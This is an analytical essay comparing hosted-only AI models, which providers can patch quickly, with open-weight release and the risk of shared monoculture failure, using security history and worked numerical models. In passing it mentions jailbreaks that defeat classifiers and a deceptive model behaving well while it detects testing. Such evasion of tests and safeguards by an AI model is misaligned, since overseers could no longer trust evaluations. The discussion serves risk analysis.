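# Instant Patching of Hosted AI Models and the Risk of Shared Failure

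## The case for hosted-only models and the objection to it

A company that has trained an AI model can offer it to the public in two main ways. It can offer it as a hosted model, which stays on servers the company controls and which people use over the internet, through an app or a programming interface (API) that other companies build into their own software. A hosted model is "API-only" if the company offers it in no other way. Or the company can release it as an open-weight model by publishing its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone with the hardware can download and run it.

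Whether to keep a model hosted-only matters most for frontier models, the most capable at a given time, because their faults could do the most damage. A host can correct or withdraw its model for every user at once, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Many developers and safety researchers treat this difference as a main reason for keeping the most capable models API-only. Critics reply that millions of people then depend on a handful of companies, so one flaw, outage, break-in or government order affects all of them at once. Both points are correct as far as they go, and the dispute is over which matters more and under what conditions.

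Some arrangements fall between hosted-only and fully open release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, training data and code are free to everyone. Some hosts let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a particular job. The customized version still runs on the host's servers, and the host can still change it or switch it off.

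### How a hosted model is served

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the text goes to the provider's servers, which process it out of the user's sight and send back an answer. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as this whole hidden procedure, which may include processing before the model, one or more language models, and processing afterwards. Typically, the provider's software checks the user's account, adds the provider's instructions before the user's text, and passes the result through a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests it classifies as dangerous. The model then computes an answer from its weights, and a second classifier may check the answer before the user sees it.

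A patch is any change after release that corrects a fault, and this arrangement leaves four places to make one. The instructions are the easiest to change because they are ordinary text, and rewriting them doesn't require retraining the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that putting "Reasoning: low" in the instructions makes the two models it covers reason at less length. But a model may not follow its instructions, and a determined user can try to persuade it to ignore them.

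A provider can also patch its classifiers. When it learns of a new jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, it can train a classifier to catch the jailbreak without changing the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates such filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but notes that they use extra computing power and that some attacks still defeat them.

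Changing the weights is a deeper fix and usually takes longer, because the provider has to retrain the model and then check that the repair has broken nothing else. Rolling back to an earlier version is quicker, if that version is free of the fault. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025 after an update made the model excessively flattering (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

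Finally, the provider can control access by banning a user, capping the number of requests, restricting the model to approved customers or turning it off. These measures work even when nobody yet understands the fault. The user does not have to install anything in any of the four cases, and in most of them may never notice a change.

### What a download changes

The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models is a file of about 61 gigabytes that runs on a single high-end graphics processor, and the smaller runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Casper and colleagues put downloads of the larger one at more than three million a month from a single website. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but the old copies would keep running wherever their owners had put them. The company acknowledged in the model card that attackers could retrain the models for harm and that it would have no way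 to add protections or revoke access. It also warned businesses that they might have to build their own versions of the safeguards that come with its hosted products.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls a developer loses over each downloaded copy: monitoring, rate limits, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. A developer can ship a classifier with the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave it out. Websites that distribute models can take one down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a real barrier to casual wrongdoers but not to motivated ones, who can find a copy elsewhere. Since a developer cannot undo publication, both *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) strongly emphasize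 what happens before release. The latter recommends opening access gradually, so that the developer can watch how people use the model and still change course.

In return, the downloader gets a version that no company can alter or take away, though how much independence this provides is debatable. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) points out that open-weight models usually come without their training data, so users can adjust a faulty model's behaviour but cannot rebuild it. They may have to rely on the original developer to fix faults in the architecture or data, much as customers of a hosted model would. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) adds that the developer may stop releasing new versions, or release them on worse terms, leaving an organization that relied on them without a workable upgrade.

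### The argument for patching

OpenAI (2020) made an early version of the argument when it launched its first API. It gave three reasons for not publishing the models: selling access paid for its research, the models were too large for most people to run, and an API let it respond to misuse, whereas it could not adjust access to a published model. The safety reason came last and supported a choice that was also good for business. This overlap is a reason to examine each step of the argument, though it does not make the argument wrong.

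1. Some serious faults in a frontier model will come to light only after its release.
2. The provider of a hosted model can see those faults, because all use passes through its servers.
3. The provider can fix them quickly.
4. The fix reaches every user.
5. No downloadable model offers the same protection.

Hosted-only release is therefore safer where faults could do grave harm, provided that it creates no comparable danger of its own.

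*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, is the fullest early statement. It gives several reasons for premise 1. Methods for testing models are immature. Some dangers appear only when a model interacts with other systems or with people trying to misuse it. A deceptive model might behave well while it detects that it is being tested. Users also keep finding ways to get more out of a model after release, for instance by connecting it to new tools, so the system in use a year later is not quite the one the developer tested.

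Their remedy is five kinds of "deployment correction". A provider can restrict particular users, by blocking some or by admitting only those on an approved list. It can limit how often people use the model, for example by capping prompts per hour. It can restrict what the model does, by filtering its output, shortening the amount of text it can take into account or trying to train a dangerous ability out of it. They caution that such training often steers a model away from using an ability without removing it. The provider can also forbid certain uses, such as those where a failure would injure people. Finally, it can shut the model down, which may mean anything from taking it off the market to destroying it.

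The corrections are part of a four-stage process that O'Brien and colleagues adapted from incident response in computer security. In the preparation stage, the company works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for acting, decides who has authority to act and agrees with customers on fallback systems that take over when the model is unavailable. The later stages are monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. In their biological weapons example, the threshold is evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company then calls an emergency meeting, limits the model to safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has a repair. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containing an incident from remedying its cause. A patch can prevent the next case, but it can't bring back a design the user has already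 circulated.

O'Brien and colleagues limit all of this to models that the developer or another upstream party still controls. They write that the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for open models. This is premise 5, probably the most secure of the five.

The other premises need more support. On premise 2, the same authors expect providers to struggle with too much data, too many false alarms and attackers who spread their activity out over time. A provider may also see more of how its model is used, but independent researchers can examine an open-weight model much more closely than a hosted one. Premise 3 assumes that the provider is willing to act as well as able to. Pulling a model loses money and damages the provider's reputation, and customers may go to a less careful competitor. Even a willing provider can be too slow. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, attackers use a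 rival's leaked model to write prompts that defeat a hosted model's filters, and the company removes the model for everybody because it cannot fix the weaknesses fast enough. Premise 4 fails wherever a business partner holds its own copy of the weights and does not make the same change. It also fails temporarily under version pinning, which lets a customer stay on a fixed version while others move on.

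The objection follows from another warning in the paper, that customers come to depend on a model. O'Brien and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as more people adopt models and put them to more sensitive uses. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, when hardly anything relied on either. Shutting down a model that whole industries rely on could cause deaths in some of them. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want contracts to require fallbacks, although they concede that in some settings it would be wiser not to use the AI model in the first place.

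### The objection

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as a ban on open-weight models. They argue that such policies reduce competition and that when many applications rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit it in all of them. They cite the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s as a precedent. The underlying condition is known in computer security as a monoculture, a population of systems so alike that one fault can affect most of them.

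1. A large share of use depends on a few hosted models.
2. What goes wrong with one of those models, or with its provider, reaches everyone who depends on it at the same time.
3. Those users cannot repair the fault themselves, and many have no fallback ready.
4. Many failures at once do more harm than the same number spread out over time.
5. Hosted-only release makes the dependence greater than it would otherwise be.

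If all five hold, hosted-only release creates a collective risk that grows with the model's success. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) explains why customers will not remove that risk on their own. Each firm may be sensible to choose the best model available, and none can see how many others have chosen it.

Premise 4 often goes unstated, perhaps because it seems obvious. When one firm's system fails, its customers can switch to another and specialists are free to help, but neither is possible when every firm's system fails at once. The premise still needs evidence of how much worse a simultaneous failure would be. Premise 5 is more doubtful. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) attributes concentration mainly to the enormous cost of developing a leading model and to advantages that accumulate for whoever is ahead. Those pressures would exist even if every developer published its weights,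 so the objection has to show that hosted-only release adds to them.

Kapoor and Narayanan have another objection to the case for patching, and it does not depend on concentration. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. If that is right, withdrawing a dangerous hosted model keeps its abilities out of circulation only until an open-weight model catches up. The delay may help if defenders use it to prepare, but it offers much less protection than the word "recall" suggests.

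The two arguments also share a premise. The fourth step of the case for patching is that a change by the provider reaches everyone, and the second step of the objection is nearly the same. If a provider can get a repair to every user within the hour, a mistake in an update will reach them just as fast.

### Four different harms

Writers who warn of a "single point of failure" often mean several risks, and fast patching affects each risk differently.

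A shared flaw is a fault in the model itself, such as a bias or a weakness to a certain jailbreak, that appears in every application built on it while the service appears to run normally. Patching suits this kind of harm best, but the harm is not limited to hosted models. Everyone who builds with a popular open-weight model also inherits its flaws, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that separately developed models may share weaknesses too, because they seem to process information in similar ways.

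During an outage, users can't reach a hosted model even if the model itself works perfectly. A downloaded copy has an advantage here because it keeps working on the user's own machine when the developer's servers are down. Fixing problems after deployment also disrupts the operations of those who rely on the model, according to the same report that says hosts can roll out fixes universally.

An intruder who breaches a central provider may steal customers' data, of which the provider holds a great deal, or the model's weights. Stolen weights are something like an open-weight model in the hands of people with no reason to keep its safeguards. The provider cannot monitor or patch the stolen copy, so premises 2 and 4 of the case for patching fail for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but expressed doubt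 that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

The last harm is control by whoever can change the model or switch it off, which can occur even when nothing malfunctions. A provider may alter a model to suit itself, refuse a legitimate kind of work or yield to a government. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* reports that Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, had to switch away from the commercial APIs to read the logs of a breach of its own systems. As an example of government pressure, the later Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites the designation of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as a supply-chain risk. The shutdown of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how abruptly a leading model can disappear. Faster patching does not reduce this harm, because the harm comes from the same power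 to change the model that patching requires.

### Hosted does not mean concentrated

At the frontier, use of hosted models is often concentrated among a few providers, but hosting doesn't require concentration, because many companies can host the same model. Many people who use open-weight models never download them. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) explains that the largest ones need more computing power than most users can afford, and that third-party companies run them and sell access through APIs. Each company can patch its own copy for its own customers, but not its competitors' copies.

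The harms therefore depend on different kinds of concentration. If ten companies host the same open-weight model, their customers share its flaws but not its outages, and no single company can switch it off for everyone. If one company hosts ten unrelated models, the flaws differ from model to model, but one outage can take down all ten. Ten hosts that rent computers from the same cloud provider may also go down together. A policy against downloads would rule out the first arrangement for frontier models, but it would still permit several competing developers to each host their own.

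### What would count as evidence

For the case for patching, the most useful quantity is exposure time, which runs from the moment a fault first reaches users until they are protected. It has four parts:

exposure time = detection + decision + repair + uptake

Hosting reliably shortens only the time it takes to distribute a fix. A provider that takes three weeks to notice a fault and an hour to distribute the fix still leaves its users exposed for three weeks. The evidence on shared failure is thinner. The *International AI Safety Report* found little research on predicting or mitigating single points of failure in AI, and no reliable way to foresee how a failure would spread through connected systems.

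| Premise | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Patching 1: faults emerge after release | Records of serious faults that testing before release had missed |
| Patching 2: the provider can see them | Whether the provider, its users or outside researchers noticed each fault first |
| Patching 3: it can fix them quickly | Dated accounts of detection, decision and repair; tests of whether repairs survive new attacks |
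| Patching 4: the fix reaches everyone | Numbers of customers on pinned versions; copies in the hands of partners or thieves |
| Patching 5: no download offers the same | Experiments on stripping safeguards from downloaded models; counts of old versions still in use |
| Objection 1: use depends on a few models | Market shares by actual use, at the level of model, host and cloud |
| Objection 2: failures arrive together | Experiments on whether different models make the same mistakes; records of outages and breaches |
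| Objection 3: users cannot protect themselves | How many customers switched to a fallback in past outages, and how well it served them |
| Objection 4: simultaneous failure is worse | Losses from mass failures compared with losses from scattered ones |
| Objection 5: hosted-only release adds to dependence | Changes in concentration after strong open-weight models appear or are withdrawn |

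## What theory says about fast repair and identical systems

Computer security specialists were arguing about identical systems long before anyone offered a language model through an API. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report by seven specialists on Microsoft's dominance of desktop computing, gave the classic warning. A trade association that had long urged regulators to act on that dominance published the report, though it stated that the seven reached their conclusions independently.

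In 2002 Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States, so a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, was very likely to find Windows on its next target. Geer and colleagues distinguished redundancy from diversification. Redundancy means keeping spares, like a hospital's backup generator, and it works well against random faults. It does little against an attack that exploits a software flaw, because the spare has the same flaw. Limiting that damage requires diversification, which means running different kinds of system. A provider that runs one model in a dozen data centres has plenty of redundancy but no diversification against a flaw in the model's weights.

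The other half of their argument concerned patches. By mid-September 2003, Microsoft had issued 39 mandatory patches that year, roughly one every six days. Many ordinary users did not understand the patches well enough to keep up. Operators of critical systems had a better reason to delay. Repairs to software as complex as Windows regularly introduce new faults, so they wanted to test each patch first. The Slammer worm spread through a flaw for which a patch had existed for six months. Hosting would have removed most of that delay, but careful operators could not have waited to test patches unless the host allowed version pinning.

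Geer and colleagues thought an attack could threaten a whole society only by spreading uncontrollably from machine to machine or by hitting something unique and indispensable, such as the computer that handles emergency calls. They worried less about unique targets because defenders know where those are and can concentrate people and money on protecting them. A hosted frontier model looks much more like the emergency-call computer than like a hundred million desktops. By the report's reasoning, it should be easier to defend, provided someone commits those resources. The report therefore supports the objection to hosting less strongly than the analogy with worms suggests.

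They proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the machines in a critical industry or a government, but did not derive the figure. Two years later Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, cited work by Sean Gorman that found conditions worsened sharply once one platform reached 43% of the machines communicating with one another. Another of the seven, Bruce Schneier, came to doubt that a cap of this kind would achieve much. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he pointed out that potatoes in South America are resilient because there are hundreds of varieties, whereas two operating systems are little better than one. Two can even be worse if an attacker needs only one way into a network, because every additional kind of system provides another.

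### Which attacks diversity stops

In 2007 the US Air Force was requiring its new desktop computers to run virtually identical software, which worried security experts. At the Air Force's request, Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University gathered 18 speakers for a workshop on the risks. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports the findings. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) argues that the conventional view of monocultures as exceptionally vulnerable is misleading. Whether uniformity helps or hurts depends on where the weakness comes from.

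| Kind of attack | Who introduced the weakness | Identical systems | Varied systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Whoever set up the machine or added software to it | Fewer weaknesses, because experts can perfect a single setup | More weaknesses, because someone has to get every machine right |
| Technology | The builder of the software | One attack works on every machine | One attack works on some machines |
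| Trust | The designer of the network, who let its machines rely on one another | Fewer ways in | More ways in, and one is enough |

A calculation in Geer's 2005 article shows how much the configuration row can matter. Suppose that one infected computer in an organization can infect all the others. If each of y computers has probability x of infection over some period, the chance that the whole organization is infected is 1 − (1 − x)^y. With 5,000 computers, a risk of only 1 in 7,200 for each makes that chance about 50%. One carelessly configured machine in a varied network may therefore add more risk than the variety removes.

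The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead with identical desktops and add what it called artificial diversity. Software can randomly change the internal layout of each copy of a program without changing what the program does. An attack written for one copy then usually crashes another copy instead of taking it over. Windows Vista already did this for the operating system. But the method works only some of the time, and turning a break-in into a crash does not help anyone who needs the system to stay up.

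This is a well-organized argument more than an empirical finding. The participants believed that configuration mistakes were the most common source of break-ins, but they had no data on how often each kind of attack occurred and suggested that the National Security Agency might have some. They also listed the everyday advantages of uniformity (cheaper administration, simpler patching, and less retraining when people change jobs) but set them aside. These advantages are central for AI, because quick and complete repair is the main thing a host offers.

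AI models face something like all three kinds of attack. A business that runs a downloaded model may leave out the safety classifier or never install the corrected weights, which resembles a configuration mistake. A host makes those choices once for all its customers. A jailbreak is a technology attack, and one that works on a hosted model works for every customer until the host blocks it. If a company connects five different models so that each acts on the others' output, an attacker can start with any of the five.

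Uniformity may also make faults easier to notice. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed that many copies of the same program jointly monitor for flaws and attacks, so that the first copy to encounter one can alert the rest. Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020), in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, describe the same advantage for antivirus companies, which detect new threats sooner when they have more users to observe. They also warn that large targets attract attackers. They cite a formal model in which writing malware for Apple's Macs is not worthwhile until Macs reach about a sixth of the market, assuming that Macs and Windows computers are equally easy to attack. A dominant host should therefore expect to attract more attacks as well as detect more threats.

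The Air Force was also considering "thin clients", simple terminals that leave most of the work to a central server. The workshop report noted that hundreds of thousands or millions of them had never before shared a small number of data centres, and that little was known about the risks. Hosted AI models now serve far more people than that.

### When diversification pays

Chen, Kataria and Krishnan (2011), in *Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk Management*, modeled a firm that can run one software product on all its computers or divide them between two. Some attacks work on only one product and some work on both. Chen and colleagues proved that failures coincide more as the products share more flaws, and that when attackers hit the two products about equally often, any firm that dislikes risk is better off using both.

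Diversifying usually makes losses steadier without making them smaller on average. Splitting savings between two equally good shares, for example, does not change the expected return. According to *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management*, which appears to be an earlier version of the same work, using a mixture of software also lowers the average loss, because machines that fail together have to wait longer for repair. Even a firm that does not mind risk should therefore want a mixture.

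Suppose a firm has 100 computers and technicians who can repair ten a day. The computers can run either of two products. Each product is attacked once a month, and the attack disables every computer running that product but none running the other.

- With a single product, each attack disables 100 computers. The first ten are down for one day and the last ten for ten days, which adds up to 550 lost computer-days. Twelve attacks a year cost 6,600.
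- With the computers split evenly, there are 24 attacks a year, but each disables only 50 computers and costs 150 computer-days. The total is 3,600.

The same number of computers fail in both cases, so the saving comes entirely from shorter queues. But if the second product attracts three times as many attacks as the first, the mixed firm suffers 48 attacks and loses 7,200 computer-days, more than if it had used only the first. It therefore matters that the alternative is about as secure as the original, since a customer who adds a poorly protected model for variety may be worse off.

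Chen and colleagues compared two products that a firm runs itself. *Cloud Implications on Software Network Structure and Security Risks* (August, Niculescu and Shin, 2014) comes closer to the choice between hosting and downloading. In its model, a company sells software that customers install, and it can also offer a version that it hosts. The installed software is mainly at risk from a worm that spreads through unpatched copies, while the hosted version is mainly at risk from an attack aimed at the company. Such an attack reaches all the hosted customers at once, so the danger grows with their number. Customers decide which version to buy and, if they install it themselves, whether to patch it.

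When patching is expensive, adding the hosted version lowers the average customer's losses. When patching is cheap and attacks are costly, adding it can raise those losses, because the company sets prices that draw customers into riskier use. The reduction in the first case comes from spreading customers over two versions with different weaknesses, so it supports offering hosted and installed software side by side more than it supports hosting alone.

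### A worked comparison

None of these models directly compares one quickly repaired system with many slowly repaired ones. The simple calculation below does, but it is only an illustration. Its numbers are invented, and it ignores the possibility that flaws in different AI models will overlap in time.

Suppose that each AI model develops L serious flaws a year. A flaw does harm equal to the number of days it lasts multiplied by the affected share of society raised to the power a. A flaw that affects everyone for one day therefore counts as 1. The exponent a expresses how much worse it is for failures to come together:

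- At a = 1, a flaw that affects a tenth of society does a tenth of the harm, and ten such flaws are exactly as bad as one that affects everybody.
- At a = 2, it does a hundredth of the harm, so ten of them are only a tenth as bad as one that affects everybody.
- At a = 3, it does a thousandth, and ten are a hundredth as bad.

In the first arrangement, everyone uses one hosted model, and its provider repairs each flaw in d days. The provider also releases m bad updates a year, each of which reaches everyone and lasts u days.

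cost of one hosted model = L·d + m·u

In the second arrangement, people divide themselves equally among N models, and exposure to each flaw lasts D days. Both d and D include the time for detection, repair and uptake. A flaw found in only one model affects 1/N of society, and such flaws across all N models together contribute N·(1/N)^a = N^(1−a). A fraction c of flaws is common to all the models and affects everybody, regardless of N.

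cost of N models = L·D·[(1−c)·N^(1−a) + c]

Suppose that ten models each have one flaw a year, and that the host repairs a flaw in half a day while the models' owners take ten days.

| Arrangement | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hosted model, no bad updates | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One hosted model, one bad update lasting a day | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ten slowly repaired models, no common flaws | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
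| Ten slowly repaired models, 10% of flaws common | 10 | 1.9 | 1.09 |
| Ten hosts that each repair in half a day, no common flaws | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

If harm adds up linearly, hosting causes much less of it than the alternative, 0.5 against 10. At a = 2 hosting still causes less harm, 0.5 against 1, but one bad update a year that lasts a single day raises its harm to 1.5, more than the alternative's. At a = 3 hosting causes more harm even without a bad update, 0.5 against 0.1.

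Without bad updates or common flaws, hosting wins against N models if its repairs are more than N^(a−1) times as fast. Against ten models, its repairs have to be faster at a = 1, more than ten times as fast at a = 2, and more than a hundred times as fast at a = 3. The host in the example is twenty times as fast, which is enough at a = 1 and a = 2 but not at a = 3. The number of flaws does not matter as long as it is the same for every model, but it may not be the same if a dominant host attracts more attackers, as Geer, Jardine and Leverett would expect. Two flaws a year in the hosted model would produce a tie at a = 2.

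The ten models look somewhat worse when we account for two of them sometimes being faulty at once. If flaws occur independently, the ten models' cost rises from 1 to about 1.25 at a = 2 and from 0.1 to about 0.18 at a = 3. This does not change which option does best in any of the comparisons above.

Common flaws matter much more. At a = 3, hosting does better if more than about 4% of flaws are common to the ten models. Common flaws affect everyone regardless of the number of models, so the loss from using varied models can never fall below L·D·c. A host that repairs twenty times as fast and sends out no bad updates therefore does better whenever more than 5% of flaws are common, however large a is and however many models there are. A skeptic about hosting has to argue either that models fail independently or that bad updates are frequent.

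There are reasons to expect c to be well above zero. *Software Diversity for Improved Network Security* notes that even ordinary software products from different makers can contain the same vulnerabilities. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains how models trained on the same data can share mistakes. Retraining may remove errors that come from chance in the training process, such as the random numbers it starts from. But if a dataset happens to contain nobody from a small group, every model trained on it may misjudge members of that group, and retraining on the same data will not help. A group that makes up a fraction p of the population will be missing from n randomly drawn examples with probability (1−p)^n. For a group of 1%, that is about 37% with 100 examples and less than 1% with 500.

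Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, can increase c. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) found in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* that it took fewer distinct attacks to defeat a group of models after they were distilled from a common teacher.

Researchers can measure c by testing many models on the same inputs, and they can find repair times and bad updates in incident records. The exponent a is harder to measure. Chen and colleagues' repair queue and the lack of a working substitute when every provider fails are both reasons to think that a exceeds 1, but it probably depends on what the models are used for. A flaw that makes a chatbot's jokes worse may do about as much harm per person whether it affects a thousand people or a billion. A flaw that stops every hospital's scheduling software on the same morning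 would probably do more harm per patient than one that stops a single hospital's, because patients could not simply go to another hospital.

### Where speed does not help

The host has an advantage in this calculation only because d is smaller than D. If the two are equal, hosting can at best match the ten models. With both at ten days and no common flaws, the hosted model's loss is 10 at all three values of a, while the loss for the ten models is 10, 1 and 0.1.

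This can happen when nobody notices a flaw for a long time. Suppose a model gives subtly bad advice about a medicine and it takes 300 days for anyone to realize. The host then repairs it in half a day, and everyone else takes ten days. Exposure lasts 300.5 days for the host's users and 310 for everyone else, so repairing the flaw twenty times as fast reduces exposure by about 3%. At a = 2, the harm is 300.5 for the hosted model and 31 for the ten separate models. A host that sees all use of its model may notice the flaw sooner, in which case better detection helps its users far more than faster repair.

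It can also happen when the harm is irreversible and occurs before either kind of repair. Once a thief has published stolen medical records, closing the hole in an hour instead of a week doesn't help those patients. Speed still protects people whose records the thief had not reached, so even when harm is irreversible, d and D are effectively equal only to the extent that the damage is done at the start.

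However, the formula assumes that harm depends on how many people use the flawed model, so it poorly describes one kind of irreversible harm, the kind that most concerns supporters of hosted-only release. As in Schneier's point about the weakest component, someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will give it, however few other people use that model. If ten models each have one flaw that lasts ten days, some model is open to misuse for up to 100 days a year, compared with half a day for the single host. Variety among models therefore does not protect against someone who can choose among them, although it does protect the people who rely on them.

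### Several fast hosts

The two arrangements compared so far differ in both speed and number, and nothing forces them to go together. If N models each have their own host and every host repairs in d days, the cost of their flaws is

L·d·[(1−c)·N^(1−a) + c]

With ten hosts, half-day repairs and no common flaws, the damage is 0.5 at a = 1, the same as for a single host. At a = 2 it is 0.05, a tenth of the damage with one host and a twentieth of that with the ten slow models. Having several hosts also limits the damage from bad updates. If each host sends out one bad update a year that lasts a day, and they do so on different days, the total damage from flaws and bad updates at a = 2 is 0.15, against 1.5 for a single host with the same record. Most of the improvement comes from the first few hosts. At a = 2, two hosts halve the damage from flaws and three reduce it by two-thirds.

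The advantage depends on conditions that may not hold. Ten hosts of the same open-weight model have c = 1 for flaws in its weights. A smaller host may also be slower. Geer, Jardine and Leverett report that smaller financial firms suffer larger direct losses from security incidents than big ones, possibly because they invest less in protection. If the ten hosts needed two days for each repair, they would still do better at a = 2 (0.2 against 0.5) but would do worse at a = 1 (2 against 0.5). If an attacker needs only one model, ten fast hosts leave some model open for up to five days a year, which is better than a hundred days but worse than half a day.

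### Shared decision algorithms

So far, the harm has come from an attack, a flaw or a bad update. Economists and computer scientists have found that shared systems can also make a group worse off when everything works as designed and each member has chosen sensibly. The best-known result is from Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). Hedden and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) explains and reassesses that result, which is partly Raghavan's own.

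Kleinberg and Raghavan modeled two firms that hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own algorithm or with a more accurate one available to both. The firms' own algorithms make their mistakes independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate the private algorithms are, there is a more accurate public one that each firm prefers regardless of what the other does, even though the people hired are worse on average when both firms use it than when neither does.

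Another example with invented numbers helps explain this. There are three applicants, one outstanding and two ordinary. Each firm's own algorithm ranks the outstanding applicant first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%. For the public algorithm, the figures are 80%, 10% and 10%.

If both firms use the public algorithm, they hire its top two choices, so they miss the outstanding applicant whenever it ranks that person last, which is 10% of the time. If both use their own, the firm that chooses first misses the applicant 30% of the time, but the other firm then usually hires that person, so both miss only about 7% of the time. Even so, each firm does better by switching to the public algorithm. If its rival doesn't switch, switching raises a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant from about 47% to 53%. If its rival has already switched, switching too raises that chance from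 about 43% to 45%. Both firms therefore switch, and each ends up with a 45% chance instead of 47%.

The same logic could apply to companies choosing an AI model. Each may be right that the leading model is the most accurate, but if they all choose it, they may lose the second opinion that would have caught its mistakes. Better information would not prevent this, because no company has made a mistake in its own choice.

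Hedden and Raghavan nonetheless think critics have exaggerated the problems with monoculture. They examine three objections to it, mostly using hiring as an example, and consider the extreme case in which algorithms make the whole decision.

The most prominent objection to a shared algorithm is that people it ranks low will be shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs does not depend on how firms choose. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Using many algorithms also does not guarantee that a disadvantaged group will do better. Ninety algorithms are less likely than one to all put a group at the bottom, but a candidate can be left jobless without being at the bottom of any list. Somebody whom every algorithm ranks second gets no job if each firm has a different favourite. The risk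 to a group may be higher with one algorithm, higher with many, or the same, depending on the algorithms' assumed biases. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and eliminate when a single algorithm produces all the results, which is the same argument made for repairing hosted AI models centrally.

The reply is convincing for hiring, but it depends on a fixed number of places. When one firm rejects a good candidate, another can hire that person, and someone gets the job either way. Hedden and Raghavan recognize exceptions. Every film festival could give its prize to the same actor, for example. They leave medicine and criminal justice to later work. Most uses of a general-purpose AI model are like the film prizes. If a model gives a million people the same wrong answer about a drug, no other group gets a better answer as a result. Their rebuttal therefore does little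 to weaken the worry about shared flaws in AI models.

The objection from agency has two opposite versions. The first is that a single algorithm gives people too little chance to improve their prospects, because a rejected applicant cannot learn from the experience and try a different test. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications, and that being able to make many applications mainly helps the well-off. The second is that a single algorithm gives people too much incentive to raise their score without becoming any better. Hedden and Raghavan accept that this can happen, but note that with many algorithms people may still benefit from picking one firm and gaming its test. Jailbreaks raise a similar worry, because people have more to gain from studying a widely used model. Having more models does not remove that incentive, but it makes each successful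 jailbreak less useful against the people who rely on the models.

Hedden and Raghavan take the objection from information more seriously. Many independent judges together have more information than one judge of the same quality, as the hiring example shows. But models that reach this conclusion generally assume that the judges' errors are independent, which Hedden and Raghavan consider implausible for both people and algorithms. Algorithms often learn from overlapping data, and human recruiters share prejudices about looks and accents. Market forces should also limit the damage, because if everyone relies on the same algorithm, a firm can profit by finding the good candidates that the algorithm overlooks. They cite a generalization of a 2025 result by Kleinberg and colleagues, which implies that when firms are free to choose their methods, the outcome is worth at least half of the best possible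 one. Half would still be a large loss, but they expect a much smaller one outside contrived cases.

Hedden and Raghavan find the version about learning over time perhaps the most compelling. In it, people choose one after another between two options, always taking the one with the better record so far. If the better option has a run of bad luck at the start, everyone who sees that record will avoid it, and nobody will discover the mistake. When people form separate groups that see only their own records, at least one group is likely to keep trying the better option. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups identify the better option more often than a single group. In practice, search engines and streaming services reduce the problem by deliberately showing some results they rate lower to learn about them.

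Their general remedy is to put the variety inside the shared system. In simulations with 1,000 job candidates, they gave each firm its own imperfect estimate of every candidate's ability. Firms did worst when they all used a single estimate of the same quality, better when each used its own, and best when they all used the average of everyone's estimates. This last kind of monoculture keeps the independent information and applies all of it to every decision. They are unsure how often it is practical, since somebody still has to pay for all the separate estimates.

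An AI provider could do something similar by running several independently trained models behind one interface and comparing their answers. That would lower the risk that one model's mistake reaches everyone, but each answer would take more computing power. This approach would not protect customers from an outage or reduce the provider's control.

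## Experiments on whether different models fail together

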